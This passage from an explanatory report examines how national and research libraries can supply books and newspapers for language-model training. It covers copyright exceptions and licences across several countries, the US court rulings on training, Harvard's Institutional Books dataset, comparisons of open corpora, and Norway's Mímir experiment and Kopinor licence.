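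Slovenia found a solution between relying on a copyright exception and buying rights. After two years of negotiations, its national library agreed in June 2026 to open its digitised collection, including works still in copyright, to the team developing GAMS, a family of Slovene models. The agreement is based on copyright and legal deposit law. In return for access, the team must give the resulting datasets to the library, which can offer them to other research projects.

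### Licences that reach absent authors

A library that wants to do more than the exceptions allow, such as putting books online, needs permission from the copyright owners. For a large collection, this means finding thousands of authors, heirs and defunct publishers. Since the 1960s, the Nordic countries have handled this problem with extended collective licences, which also cover owners who don't belong to the organisation that negotiates them. The organisation must represent a substantial share of the authors or publishers in the field. Non-members are paid on the same terms as members and can withdraw their works.

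Article 12 of the 2019 directive allows every member state to adopt this mechanism where getting individual permissions would be impractical. The state must ensure that the organisation is representative, treats members and outsiders equally, and publicises the licence, and that owners can easily withdraw at any time. The licence covers use only within the country that authorised it, which is awkward for AI because people anywhere can download open weights. Norway has nevertheless chosen to pay for a licence to train on protected works.

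Paying authors costs a library money that Article 3 would let it keep, but it avoids disputes over what counts as research and answers part of the authors' complaint. Licensing may not be good policy for AI in general, however. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the *Like Company* case, a group of independent copyright scholars warns that a hasty judgment could push Europe into a licensing economy. They fear that multinationals from outside Europe would then sell AI as a service while the questions of consent and fair payment remained unsolved.

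The law also limits how easily a state can license works on behalf of authors who have not come forward. In 2012 France let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print twentieth-century books unless the author objected within six months. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the scheme in 2016, in *Soulier and Doke*, because it did not ensure that each author learned of it. The 2019 directive then created a specific rule for out-of-commerce works, which the public can no longer obtain through normal channels.

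Under this rule, a representative organisation can license a heritage institution to copy such works from its permanent collection and put them online for non-commercial purposes, even when some owners are not members. If no representative organisation exists, an exception lets the library publish the works on a non-commercial website. The library must first list them for six months on a public EU portal, and an owner can withdraw a work at any time.

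The 1998 novel could easily qualify, since many novels go out of print within a few years. The rule wouldn't let the library sell the text to a developer, but once the novel is online, a company could argue that it has lawful access and may mine the book under Article 4. A publisher that still cared about the book could opt out, but an author who had forgotten it or an heir who never knew of it probably wouldn't.

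### Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Japan has one of the most permissive laws. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work by any means, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. This covers commercial training, and owners have no opt-out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In its 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gives copying a database that its owner sells for analysis as an example of such harm, and tells developers not to collect from sites they know carry pirated works.

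Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works to train software. The exception covers commercial users, and contracts cannot override it. Users need lawful access to the work, and they may share their copies only to let someone verify the results or to collaborate on related research. A library in Singapore could train a model on a deposited novel and give a partner a copy to verify the results, but this exception would not let it publish the text as an open dataset.

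British law is narrower. Since 2014 it has allowed people with lawful access to copy works for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, and they may not transfer the copies without permission. A British library could train a model on printed books for its own research. If it planned from the start to release the model for business use, it would struggle to show that its sole purpose was non-commercial. In late 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, which would have brought British law closer to Article 4. Musicians, writers and publishers protested, and in 2025 the then technology secretary said that presenting the opt-out as the preferred option had been a mistake.

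### The United States

The United States has no specific copyright exception for text and data mining, so developers and libraries rely on fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Judges look favourably on "transformative" uses, which serve a different purpose from the original.

Libraries won the first important case on mass scanning, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, holds scans that Google made of their books. A federal appeals court found that copying whole books to build a search engine was fair use. The search told readers which pages contained a word but showed none of the text. Ten years later the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which had lent complete scans of books to the public, one reader at a time for each printed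 copy it held. American libraries may therefore scan protected books to analyse them, but not to offer the scans for reading.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied fair use to language models within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company then destroyed. But he found that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library.

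The pirated books led to the $1.5 billion settlement, which received preliminary court approval in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay about $3,000, before legal fees, for each of roughly 480,000 works. It would have risked far more at trial, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. The settlement covered only books with a timely American copyright registration, which excluded many foreign authors whose books were on the same pirate sites.

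In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's training of its Llama models on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Judge Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competing authors. Neither ruling binds other courts. The US Copyright Office took a view closer to Judge Chhabria's in a May 2025 report, but considered non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the model's output does not reproduce the works.

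An American library that trained a research model on the books it holds would have a strong fair use defence. Not all of Judge Alsup's reasoning would apply, because a library keeps the printed book after scanning it, but *HathiTrust* covers that situation more directly. No comparable ruling would let the library give a developer the scanned text of books still in copyright, and Harvard's public release contains only works in the public domain. A company that wants recent books can buy and scan them itself for far less than the $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated ones.

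## Turning scanned books and newspapers into training data

Scanning a book produces photographs of its pages, but a language model needs text. To turn the scans into training data, a library has to collect the files, check each volume's copyright status, measure how accurately the OCR software read the pages, and decide how to handle errors and duplicates. Cargnelutti and colleagues documented all these steps for Harvard's Institutional Books 1.0, released in June 2025, and published their code.

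### From a million scans to a public dataset

Google scanned Harvard's books and kept the files. Partner libraries can collect their scans through GRIN, a Google system that listed 1,075,899 Harvard volumes. Each volume came as one encrypted file with the page images, the text from Google's OCR and the catalogue data. Google had to convert most of the files before the Harvard team could download them.

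The team obtained 1,004,977 volumes. It does not know why the other 70,922 were missing, but suspects that Google had catalogue records for books that nobody scanned. About 400 of the volumes it obtained had fewer than 100 tokens, so the team counted them as having no text. The rest contain 394 million pages, or about 390 per volume.

The team looked up every book's barcode in HathiTrust's database rather than researching copyright itself. HathiTrust holds copies of the same scans under the same barcodes and has already recorded a copyright status for nearly all of them. The team kept volumes that HathiTrust lists as public domain, as public domain in the United States, or as dedicated to the public by their owners. It excluded 16,902 volumes in copyright, 3,951 whose status HathiTrust had not settled, and 134 under Creative Commons licences that set conditions. After dropping the last few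 volumes without text, it had 983,004 to release.

Copyright removed only about 2 per cent of the volumes the team had retrieved, because Google scanned mostly old books at Harvard. A library that had scanned everything it owned, as Norway's nearly has, would lose a much larger share.

About a fifth of the released volumes, some 196,000, have the status "public domain in the United States". Many of these could still be in copyright in Europe, where protection usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Cargnelutti and colleagues consider the risk relatively low but leave users to check their local law. To be safe, a European developer would have to recheck those volumes or leave them out.

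### Judging the text

OCR software misreads faded type, unusual fonts and complicated layouts, and a model trained on the resulting text learns from these errors too. The Harvard team had two quality scores for most volumes, one from Google and one from OCRoscope, a program by the French company Pleias that checks whether short stretches of text look like a language it recognizes. The averages were almost identical, at 88.4 and 88.2 out of 100.

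This agreement is only limited evidence of the text's quality. For books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries the two scores differ by about ten points, and the team could not fully explain why. OCRoscope recognises only about 80 languages, while the collection contains more than 250. A score of 88 also does not mean that 88 per cent of the words are right. Measuring that would require comparing the text with the page images.

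A cruder measure, the number of tokens per word, was good at finding complete OCR failures. Clean English needs about 1.25 tokens per word, and garbled text needs many more. English volumes that scored very badly consisted mainly of tables, graphs and sheet music, which OCR turns into nonsense.

Repeated text makes a model perform worse and memorise more, so the team looked for duplicates using Simhash, which reduces each text to a short fingerprint that near-identical texts share. It then discarded matches between volumes in different languages or of clearly different lengths. A manual check of 100 groups found 97 per cent of them correct. The method flagged 41,366 volumes, 3.8 per cent of the collection, as surplus copies. The team kept them all in the dataset and listed the likely duplicates for each volume, so that users can decide whether to remove them.

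Harvard's catalogue listed only one language for most volumes, so the team split every volume into passages of up to 768 characters and ran a language detector on each one. English accounts for 44 per cent of the tokens, German for 17 per cent and French for 14 per cent. Seventeen languages have more than a billion tokens each. The team also found books that print an original and its translation side by side, including one catalogued as Latin that was about 61 per cent French. Such books are useful for teaching a model to translate.

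The figures for rare languages are doubtful, however. The detector labeled 650 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language that its designers published in 1951. Few of the books are that recent, so the detector probably misclassified Latin or Italian text. Anyone hoping to use the collection for a small language should check the pages before trusting the count.

Only 43 per cent of the volumes had any subject information in the catalogue. The team trained a small model on the clearest of these records and used it to assign each volume to one of twenty broad subjects. Literature and language make up 24 per cent of the collection, law 13 per cent, philosophy and religion 12 per cent, and science 11 per cent. Medicine accounts for 3 per cent and technology for less than 2 per cent. In a test, the model matched existing classifications 97.8 per cent of the time, but no librarian checked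 its choices for individual volumes.

### Repairing the text

A printed page breaks sentences across lines, splits words with hyphens, and has a page number and often a running title at the top. Google's OCR had copied all of these into the text. The team had Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, label about 235,000 lines from 5,000 random pages by type, such as paragraph text, heading or page number, and then trained a much smaller model on those labels. The smaller model's labels matched Phi-4's on only 71 per cent of test lines, so the team combined its predictions with rules about position and punctuation to rebuild paragraphs and remove page numbers.

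The layout repair covered about 860,000 volumes in the five most common languages and took five days on a single Apple chip. The repaired text is about 1 per cent shorter, and its tokens-per-word score improved. But the model identified only 7 million page numbers in 335 million pages, so many probably remain in the text. The process doesn't correct misread letters. The release includes both the original and the repaired version.

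Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with unrestricted gifts, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, contributed computing and storage. The dataset's first release forbids commercial use, although both donors are commercial developers. The books are out of copyright, so this restriction presumably rests on the terms users accept when they download the text. The catalogue data is open to everyone, and the team shares the page images with researchers and libraries that ask to review them.

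### Three other open corpora

Pleias has built a much larger collection from many libraries. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes just under 2 trillion tokens of public domain and openly licensed text, of which 886 billion (44 per cent) come from digitised books and newspapers. The rest is government documents, scientific papers, computer code and a few websites. The largest block of library text is 199 billion tokens of American newspapers that the Library of Congress had put online, followed by English-language books and newspapers from several sources and 111 billion tokens of French newspapers. Most of the French text comes from the national library's open data programme, so an AI company now uses text that France paid to digitise in the 2010s. The French culture ministry supported Pleias's project.

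Langlais and colleagues repair text more aggressively than Harvard does. Their program OCRonos, built on Meta's Llama 3 model, corrects misread words, rejoins broken ones and restores the text's structure. They concede that on badly damaged pages it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool", meaning that a language model has supplied some of the words in a supposedly historical document. Meta has not fully disclosed Llama 3's training data, which also makes the provenance of the repaired text less clear.

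Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) discarded badly scanned books when they built the Common Pile v0.1, a 7.6-terabyte English-language collection from 30 sources. Nearly two thirds of the collection is computer code, and only about 3 per cent is public domain books. The researchers scored each scanned book by how common its words are in modern English and dropped those with too many improbable words, which usually indicate OCR errors. Together with filters for offensive language, boilerplate and duplicates, this shrank the Library of Congress books by 26 per cent and a set of American books from before 1929 by 37 per cent. The word-frequency test may also penalise old spelling and specialist vocabulary, so some of the discarded text may have been accurate.

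*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) applies the strictest legal rules of these collections. It accepts only documents that were never in copyright, like most works of the US federal government, documents that have since entered the public domain, and documents whose licences impose almost no conditions. The collection contains 132 million documents from 16 sources, nearly all of them legal or governmental. KL3M also has the most thorough provenance records. Every training file points back to the original document, which the project stores with its source, licence and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change.

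| Corpus | Size | Library books and newspapers | Treatment of bad OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | All | Scores volumes and repairs layout |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | 44% | Corrects or rewrites the text |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, or 1.8 after filtering | About 3% before filtering | Discards the document |
| KL3M | 580 billion tokens in the ready-made training set | Almost none | Flags or excludes low-scoring documents |

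The projects disagree about what is legally safe. Bommarito and colleagues say a cursory look at the version of Common Corpus available to them turned up a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material. Kandpal and colleagues object that Common Corpus takes scientific papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue with unreliable licence information, and does not keep a full licence record for every document. These complaints mainly concern its non-library parts, and Langlais's team says it records the source and licence for the vast majority of the corpus. KL3M and GPT-NL exclude Wikipedia because of its licence, while Common Corpus and the Common Pile include it. KL3M and the Common Pile also reject noncommercial licences, so neither could include Harvard's release under its original terms.

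### How well models trained on open text perform

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The table gives percentage scores. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The third column is the average of nine tests, leaving out the two on coding.

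| Model and training tokens | All 11 tests | Without coding | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1, 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 34.8 | 76.2 |
| MPT, 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 77.6 |
| Comma, 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2, 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 45.8 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM, 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 74.1 |
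| Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

Comma, which was trained on open text, did about as well on average as models trained on unlicensed text, but only because of its scores on two coding tests. Without those tests, it falls one to two points behind. It does well on academic knowledge, probably because scientific papers make up more than a quarter of its training text. It does badly on everyday scenes because that text includes few personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials.

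The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3, a 2025 model of similar size that trained on 18 to 36 times as much text, performs far better. The Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion distinct tokens after filtering, so it could not supply that much text without heavy repetition. Even the first Comma model trained on much of the Common Pile's text several times, and the second repeated the same mixture, using some sources 16 times.

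Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile mixture averaged 40.8 per cent across the tests, ahead of those trained on Common Corpus (37.6) and KL3M (36.2) but behind the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus (43.7). The comparison probably exaggerates the Common Pile's lead over the other open corpora, because the team had used the same tests to decide how much of each source to put in its mixture. The tests were also all in English, while about half of Common Corpus is in other languages.

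Comma is weak evidence for the value of library books because they supplied only about 2 per cent of its training tokens. The team trained a small model on each large source separately and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. As a result, they trained Comma on only a quarter of the available Library of Congress books but made six passes through Wikipedia and most of the scientific papers. The last phase of training used only the best sources and included no public domain books.

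Using more old books does not seem to have done any harm. In a side experiment, the team trained a model mostly on patents and old books at first, which raised the books' share of all training tokens to about 9 per cent. The model averaged 53.5 per cent on the benchmarks, against 53.8 for a comparable run with the usual mixture. Other sources changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the books. The benchmarks also barely test what old books might teach, such as history or literary style.

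Pleias trained its own models on Common Corpus, where library text has a much larger share. The bigger one, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7 per cent on a multilingual grammar test, against 79.9 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On two tests of everyday reasoning it scored 53 and 54 per cent, while Gemma scored 59 on both. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. Langlais and colleagues describe the overall results as comparable to those of other models of that size, which is fair for grammar but overstates the reasoning results.

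### How much of a corpus library text could fill

Harvard's release would make up 0.7 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger model, and the library text in Common Corpus would make up 2.7 per cent. Their combined share would be at most 3.4 per cent, because the two collections probably have many books in common. Filtering as strict as the Common Pile's would reduce that to a little over 2 per cent. For the smaller Mellum2, the unfiltered share would be about 11 per cent.

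These figures could rise if more libraries released their books. Harvard's team is talking to other libraries that took part in Google Books. Ten more releases the size of Harvard's would equal another 7 per cent of DeepSeek's corpus if no book were repeated, but large research libraries own many of the same books.

The 1.1 trillion tokens in the two collections would be enough for a model with about 56 billion parameters under the rule of twenty tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter. Langlais and colleagues point out that the smallest Qwen3 model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the amount set by the rule. They conclude that even their full 2 trillion tokens suit only small models. A public body could train a respectable small model on library text, but it would need other sources to match current commercial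 practice.

Library text matters more for languages other than English. Common Corpus has about 275 billion tokens of French, roughly three quarters of them from collections of old French books and newspapers. The share for German is about two thirds. Danish libraries have released little, and their collection in Common Corpus has only 0.5 billion tokens, equivalent to about 2,000 Harvard volumes.

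Most of this text would be new to developers. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb and found that less than 2 per cent of the pages overlapped. Libraries often publish scans as PDF files or in image viewers, which ordinary web crawlers handle badly. The scans are therefore a useful addition to a commercial corpus, but they replace very little of what developers scrape.

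### Why the open books are old

In the United States, copyright in older books lasts 95 years from publication, so in 2026 a library can freely release books from 1930 or earlier. Each January adds another year of books. In most of Europe, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, which can keep a book in copyright longer. A novel published in 1900 by an author who died in 1960 stays in copyright there until the end of 2030.

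Often nobody knows when an author died, particularly for newspapers with dozens of anonymous contributors. In these cases, Common Corpus includes only works published before 1884, about 140 years ago. An earlier cut-off is safer for a library but leaves it with older text. Common Corpus applied its 1884 rule to many of its European collections, including the Dutch and Spanish books.

Of the volumes in Harvard's collection with a usable date, more than half come from 1880 to 1919, and only about 3 per cent from 1930 or later. The 34,571 medical volumes therefore describe medicine almost entirely as it was before antibiotics. A developer could use them to teach a model about the history of medicine, but would need other sources for current treatment. The social attitudes in the collection are just as dated, and the books contain a good deal of offensive language.

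A text's age matters less in some fields. Bommarito and colleagues use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a recent one because many legal definitions have hardly changed. Langlais's team thinks old literature could make models better at creative writing, though it has not tested this. Creative writing accounted for more than 30 per cent of requests in one large sample of ChatGPT conversations.

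The newspapers in training data are sometimes more recent than the books. The American newspapers in Common Corpus run up to 1963, because copyright in works published before 1964 lapsed after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, and many newspaper publishers never did.

Open licences are another way to avoid the problem, since an author can release a new work immediately. Kandpal and colleagues found that, excluding old books and court decisions, about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But most openly licensed text is research, code and government material. Publishers rarely release recent novels, biographies or trade non-fiction under an open licence, so libraries can supply these only through the exceptions and licences described in the previous section.

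### What scanning costs

Harvard could release a million books cheaply because Google had already paid to scan them. A library starting now would have to pay for the scanning. The Internet Archive, an American non-profit that scans books for many libraries, has long quoted around ten cents a page. At that price, a 390-page Harvard volume would cost about $39 and the whole collection about $39 million. Fragile books and large newspaper pages cost more because staff have to handle them slowly.

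Scanning costs roughly $160 per million tokens, so scanning a new trillion-token collection would cost about $160 million. The collection would still be only 3 per cent of the size of DeepSeek's corpus. Destructive scanning is cheaper, but libraries can't use it on books they have to preserve.

A library that keeps its page images can run better OCR software over them years later without rescanning the books. Harvard's team expects that some of the tables and graphs in its scans will need new OCR before anyone can use the text.

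## How much copyrighted library text improves a model

Whether recent books are worth a licence or a legal risk depends on how much they improve a model. Researchers in Norway measured this for Norwegian in 2024 and published the results.

### The Mímir experiment

In November 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their works in training generative AI. The government wanted evidence to support any negotiations, so it asked the National Library to measure what the works contribute to such models. The library's report, *Mímir-prosjektet* (Nasjonalbiblioteket, 2024), describes a six-month project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

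For the experiment, de la Rosa and colleagues built two corpora. The "base" corpus had 40.1 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports and older books and newspapers, mostly in Norwegian and other Scandinavian languages. The "extended" corpus added books and newspapers whose copyright is controlled by publishers, for a total of 82.1 billion words.

The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, which took 270,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). Four were core models. For each of the two corpora, base and extended, the team trained one model from scratch and one starting from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open-weights model from the French company Mistral. Each core model was trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, or about three passes through the base corpus or two through the extended corpus.

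The team made nine more models by training the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, each time on one part of the publishers' material, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four were copies of the core models given instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good answers. Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 of these examples.

The team then tested the models on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills: sentiment analysis, fairness and truthfulness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian language, summarisation, translation, and the variety and readability of the model's writing. Each skill has a score out of 100, and the total is the sum of all nine. The table covers the models the team trained from scratch.

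| Training text | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | 414.0 | – |
| Extended corpus | 441.8 | +6.73% |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.37% |
| Base, then original Norwegian books and newspapers | 436.8 | +5.51% |
| Base, then all books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.23% |
| Base, then original Norwegian books | 427.9 | +3.36% |
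| Base, then nonfiction books | 427.4 | +3.22% |
| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.40% |

The paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the score, but its detailed results show that translated books also lowered it. The two groups probably overlap, since many translated books are novels.

### How far to trust the scores

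Adding up the nine scores gives a point for grammar the same weight as a point for world knowledge, although the tasks use quite different metrics. For each task, the team also kept only a model's best result across several prompts and numbers of worked examples, which makes the scores depend more on luck. The team trained each model only once and reported no test of statistical significance.

The extended model's lead over the base model does not depend entirely on this method, though. When the team ranked the core models on each metric instead of adding up scores, the extended model beat the base model in all nine skills, including the two it lost on summed scores (translation, and fairness and truthfulness).

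Sentiment analysis, Norwegian language and summarisation account for 25.5 points of the extended model's 27.9-point gain. Its world knowledge score rose only from 41.1 to 43.4. The publishers' text seems to have improved the model's Norwegian more than its knowledge of facts.

Nasjonalbiblioteket thinks the gain probably comes from the high quality of published text, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The base model was trained on the same text three times, while the extended model had twice as much distinct text. About 27 billion of the extra 42 billion words came from the publishers' books and newspapers. The other 15 billion were mostly foreign-language web text and computer code, which the team added to keep the mix of languages constant.

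This may still be the most useful comparison for a small language, because a Norwegian developer without access to publishers' books has little other Norwegian text to add and would have to train repeatedly on what it has. But the result does not show that a copyrighted book improves a model more than an equally long free text of similar quality.

The results for particular kinds of text are weaker evidence because each of those models trained for 74,000 steps, while the base model stopped at 64,000. The team did not train a base model for another 10,000 steps on its own corpus, so some of the gains of 3 to 6 per cent may come from longer training. The only control the paper reports was for hardware, with each institution training the same small model on its own machines to check that they gave similar results.

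The extra training also seems to have made the models narrower. All nine scored below the base model on reading comprehension and summarisation, and eight scored below it on translation. The exception was the newspaper model, which scored 52.9 on translation while the others scored between 37.0 and 40.6. Models trained on both newspapers and books did not improve on translation, so the high score may be a fluke. If the newspaper model had scored 40 on translation, its overall gain would have been about 3.3 per cent instead of 6.37.

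The comparison is probably least fair to fiction. All nine models trained on the same number of words, so those with smaller collections repeated them more often. The fiction model trained on its 5.3 billion words more than five times, and the newspaper model trained on its 9 billion about twice. Nasjonalbiblioteket says it is uncertain whether the same trends would appear with less repetition. It suggests removing one kind of text at a time from the extended corpus and training a new model from scratch each time, which would need about five times as much computing power.

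The team had intended to release the base corpus and its models, but when some rights holders saw the results, they asked to reinterpret the agreements that let the library use their newspapers. In response, the team removed about a billion words of newspapers, 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained new "core" models, which performed on par with the base models. A single publisher that withheld its text would therefore have little bargaining power, even if publishers as a group supplied something valuable.

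### Starting from a commercial model

The benefit of the publishers' text almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, and instruction tuning reduced it as well.

| How the team trained the models | Base | Extended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| From scratch, with instruction tuning | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| Warm start | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| Warm start, with instruction tuning | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

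The warm start alone added 66 points, more than twice the gain from the whole extended corpus. Without further training, Mistral 7B scored 448.0, higher than the extended model trained from scratch, although it was very poor at summarising Norwegian text.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that extra text helps less once a model has been trained on a great deal of it. The other is that Mistral had already trained its model on similar material. Nobody outside Mistral can check the second explanation because the company has not disclosed its training data. The team regrets not having used a model with fully documented data, such as OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2.

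If the second explanation is right, the publishers' text seems to add almost nothing in the warm-start test partly because a company had already trained the starting model on similar text. A library that starts from such a model can do well without adding any copyrighted Norwegian books of its own.

### What models lose when developers respect opt-outs

Mímir tested the effect of adding protected text in a small language. Researchers have also tested what an English model loses when its developer removes text that owners do not want used. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, told AI crawlers not to access them. This cut the corpus by 8 per cent.

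The team trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, using 100 billion tokens for each. Across ten general tests, the first averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8 per cent. When the team also removed 1,158 news sites, another 4 per cent of the text, the average was 42.6 per cent.

These differences are too small to mean anything. On one test, the filtered model beat the unfiltered one by five points, and the missing pages can hardly explain that. That result shows how much one training run can differ from another, which makes the small gaps between the Mímir models harder to interpret.

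Other sites often repeat what the blocked ones publish, so a developer can respect a newspaper's opt-out and still train on much of its reporting. This helps to explain why the losses were so small. In the unfiltered corpus, 0.35 per cent of documents shared a long passage with *The New York Times*. After filtering, 0.27 per cent still did, because other sites had republished its articles.

The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions containing deliberately altered facts. A second experiment also found a loss in medicine. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, then continued for another 100 billion tokens with or without the excluded pages. The version that continued on filtered text alone served as a kind of control that Mímir lacked. Restoring the excluded medical sites raised the score on a set of health and science questions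 from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent, and on a biomedical research test from 61.4 to 63.0. Restoring news sites made no consistent difference.

These models were small, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones memorise more and so might lose more. English also has so much free text that a developer can replace what it removes, which is much harder in Norwegian. The English results therefore don't contradict Mímir's. They suggest that English-language newspapers would gain little from trying to sell their archives as general training text, while medical publishers might have more to offer.

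### What books add

FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, so the opt-out study provides little evidence about books. Kandpal and colleagues found that a small model trained on openly licensed text did better on most tests than one trained on the Pile, an older corpus that includes the pirated Books3 collection. But the two corpora differ in many other ways, so this does not show that the books were useless.

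In his 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that books are especially good for teaching a model to work with long texts. One of Meta's experts had called books "long but consistent". Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before the company turned to pirate sites.

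*Stacked from One* (2026) compares models that continued their pretraining with and without Books3. The models without it were worse at predicting long documents. The researchers suspect this is because professional authors write well-structured, coherent text, but they didn't test that explanation.

Mímir could not have detected this benefit. Its models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,200 words, while the average book in the collection had about 37,000. The models therefore learned from short extracts, and the experiment may have underestimated the value of books compared with newspaper articles, which often fit into a single extract.

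The evidence on fiction is contradictory. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (Business Insider, 2025) describes tests, revealed in court filings, in which Meta replaced part of its Llama model's training data with pirated books and retrained the model. The score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 4.5 per cent with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6 per cent with fiction alone. The score on a test of social reasoning rose by up to 5.5 per cent.

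An earlier Meta team had reached the opposite conclusion. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors suing the company, quotes an internal note about pirated fiction. According to the note, "the upside from using these is negligible", while the legal constraints were significant. Meta at first decided against using the pirated fiction but reversed its decision in spring 2023. The filings do not show why the two sets of results differed.

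Norway's fiction model produced the most varied writing of all the models, but it was worse than the base model at reading comprehension and worse than the other eight specialised models at Norwegian grammar and punctuation. Nasjonalbiblioteket calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, who has written novels with hardly any full stops. One of the grammar tests checks comma placement, and literary fiction is not the best way to learn that.

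The library concedes that it had no good way to measure creativity in Norwegian and that its tests may be better suited to commercial and routine tasks. If a government divided payments according to these scores, novelists would get nothing, although their books probably contribute most to the kind of writing the tests barely cover.

Another approach is to test whether a model knows a particular book. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked models to fill in a character's name removed from a passage, using 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3. To separate the effect of inclusion from that of a book's fame, they used Books3's uneven coverage of publication years. Models did significantly better on books in the collection, and the effect was larger for less popular books.

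The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, argues that the reported gain of 21 to 23 per cent for some models results from the method and a very narrow definition of performance. He is right that remembering a character's name is not the same as writing or reasoning well. But the finding about less popular books matters for libraries, because a model can learn about bestsellers from web pages, while legal deposit libraries hold thousands of books that hardly anyone discusses online.

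Books may also matter more in languages with little text. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a 1.25-billion-word corpus of Pashto, which people speak mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Digitised books and government reports make up only 0.6 per cent of its documents, but they are long and supply about 7 per cent of its words. They also contribute 2.2 million distinct words that appear nowhere else in the corpus, while radio news makes up more than a third of the documents and contributes only 55,000 such words. Some of the words found only in the books and reports are probably OCR errors. Web pages still mattered most for how well a model learned to predict Pashto text.

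## Norway's paid licence and the Borealis models

After the Mímir experiment, the Norwegian government told the National Library to negotiate with rights holders and gave it money to pay newspapers. On 19 December 2025 the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which collects copying fees for Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor describes the agreement as the first of its kind in the world. The library has since released two generations of its Borealis models, whose training data includes the newspapers.

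### What the library may train on

Clause 2 of Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* lets the library copy text from newspapers published in Norway and train language models on it. So far the licence excludes photographs, illustrations, sound and video, as well as magazines, weeklies and the specialist press, although Kopinor signed on behalf of more than twenty organisations, including those representing composers and photographers.

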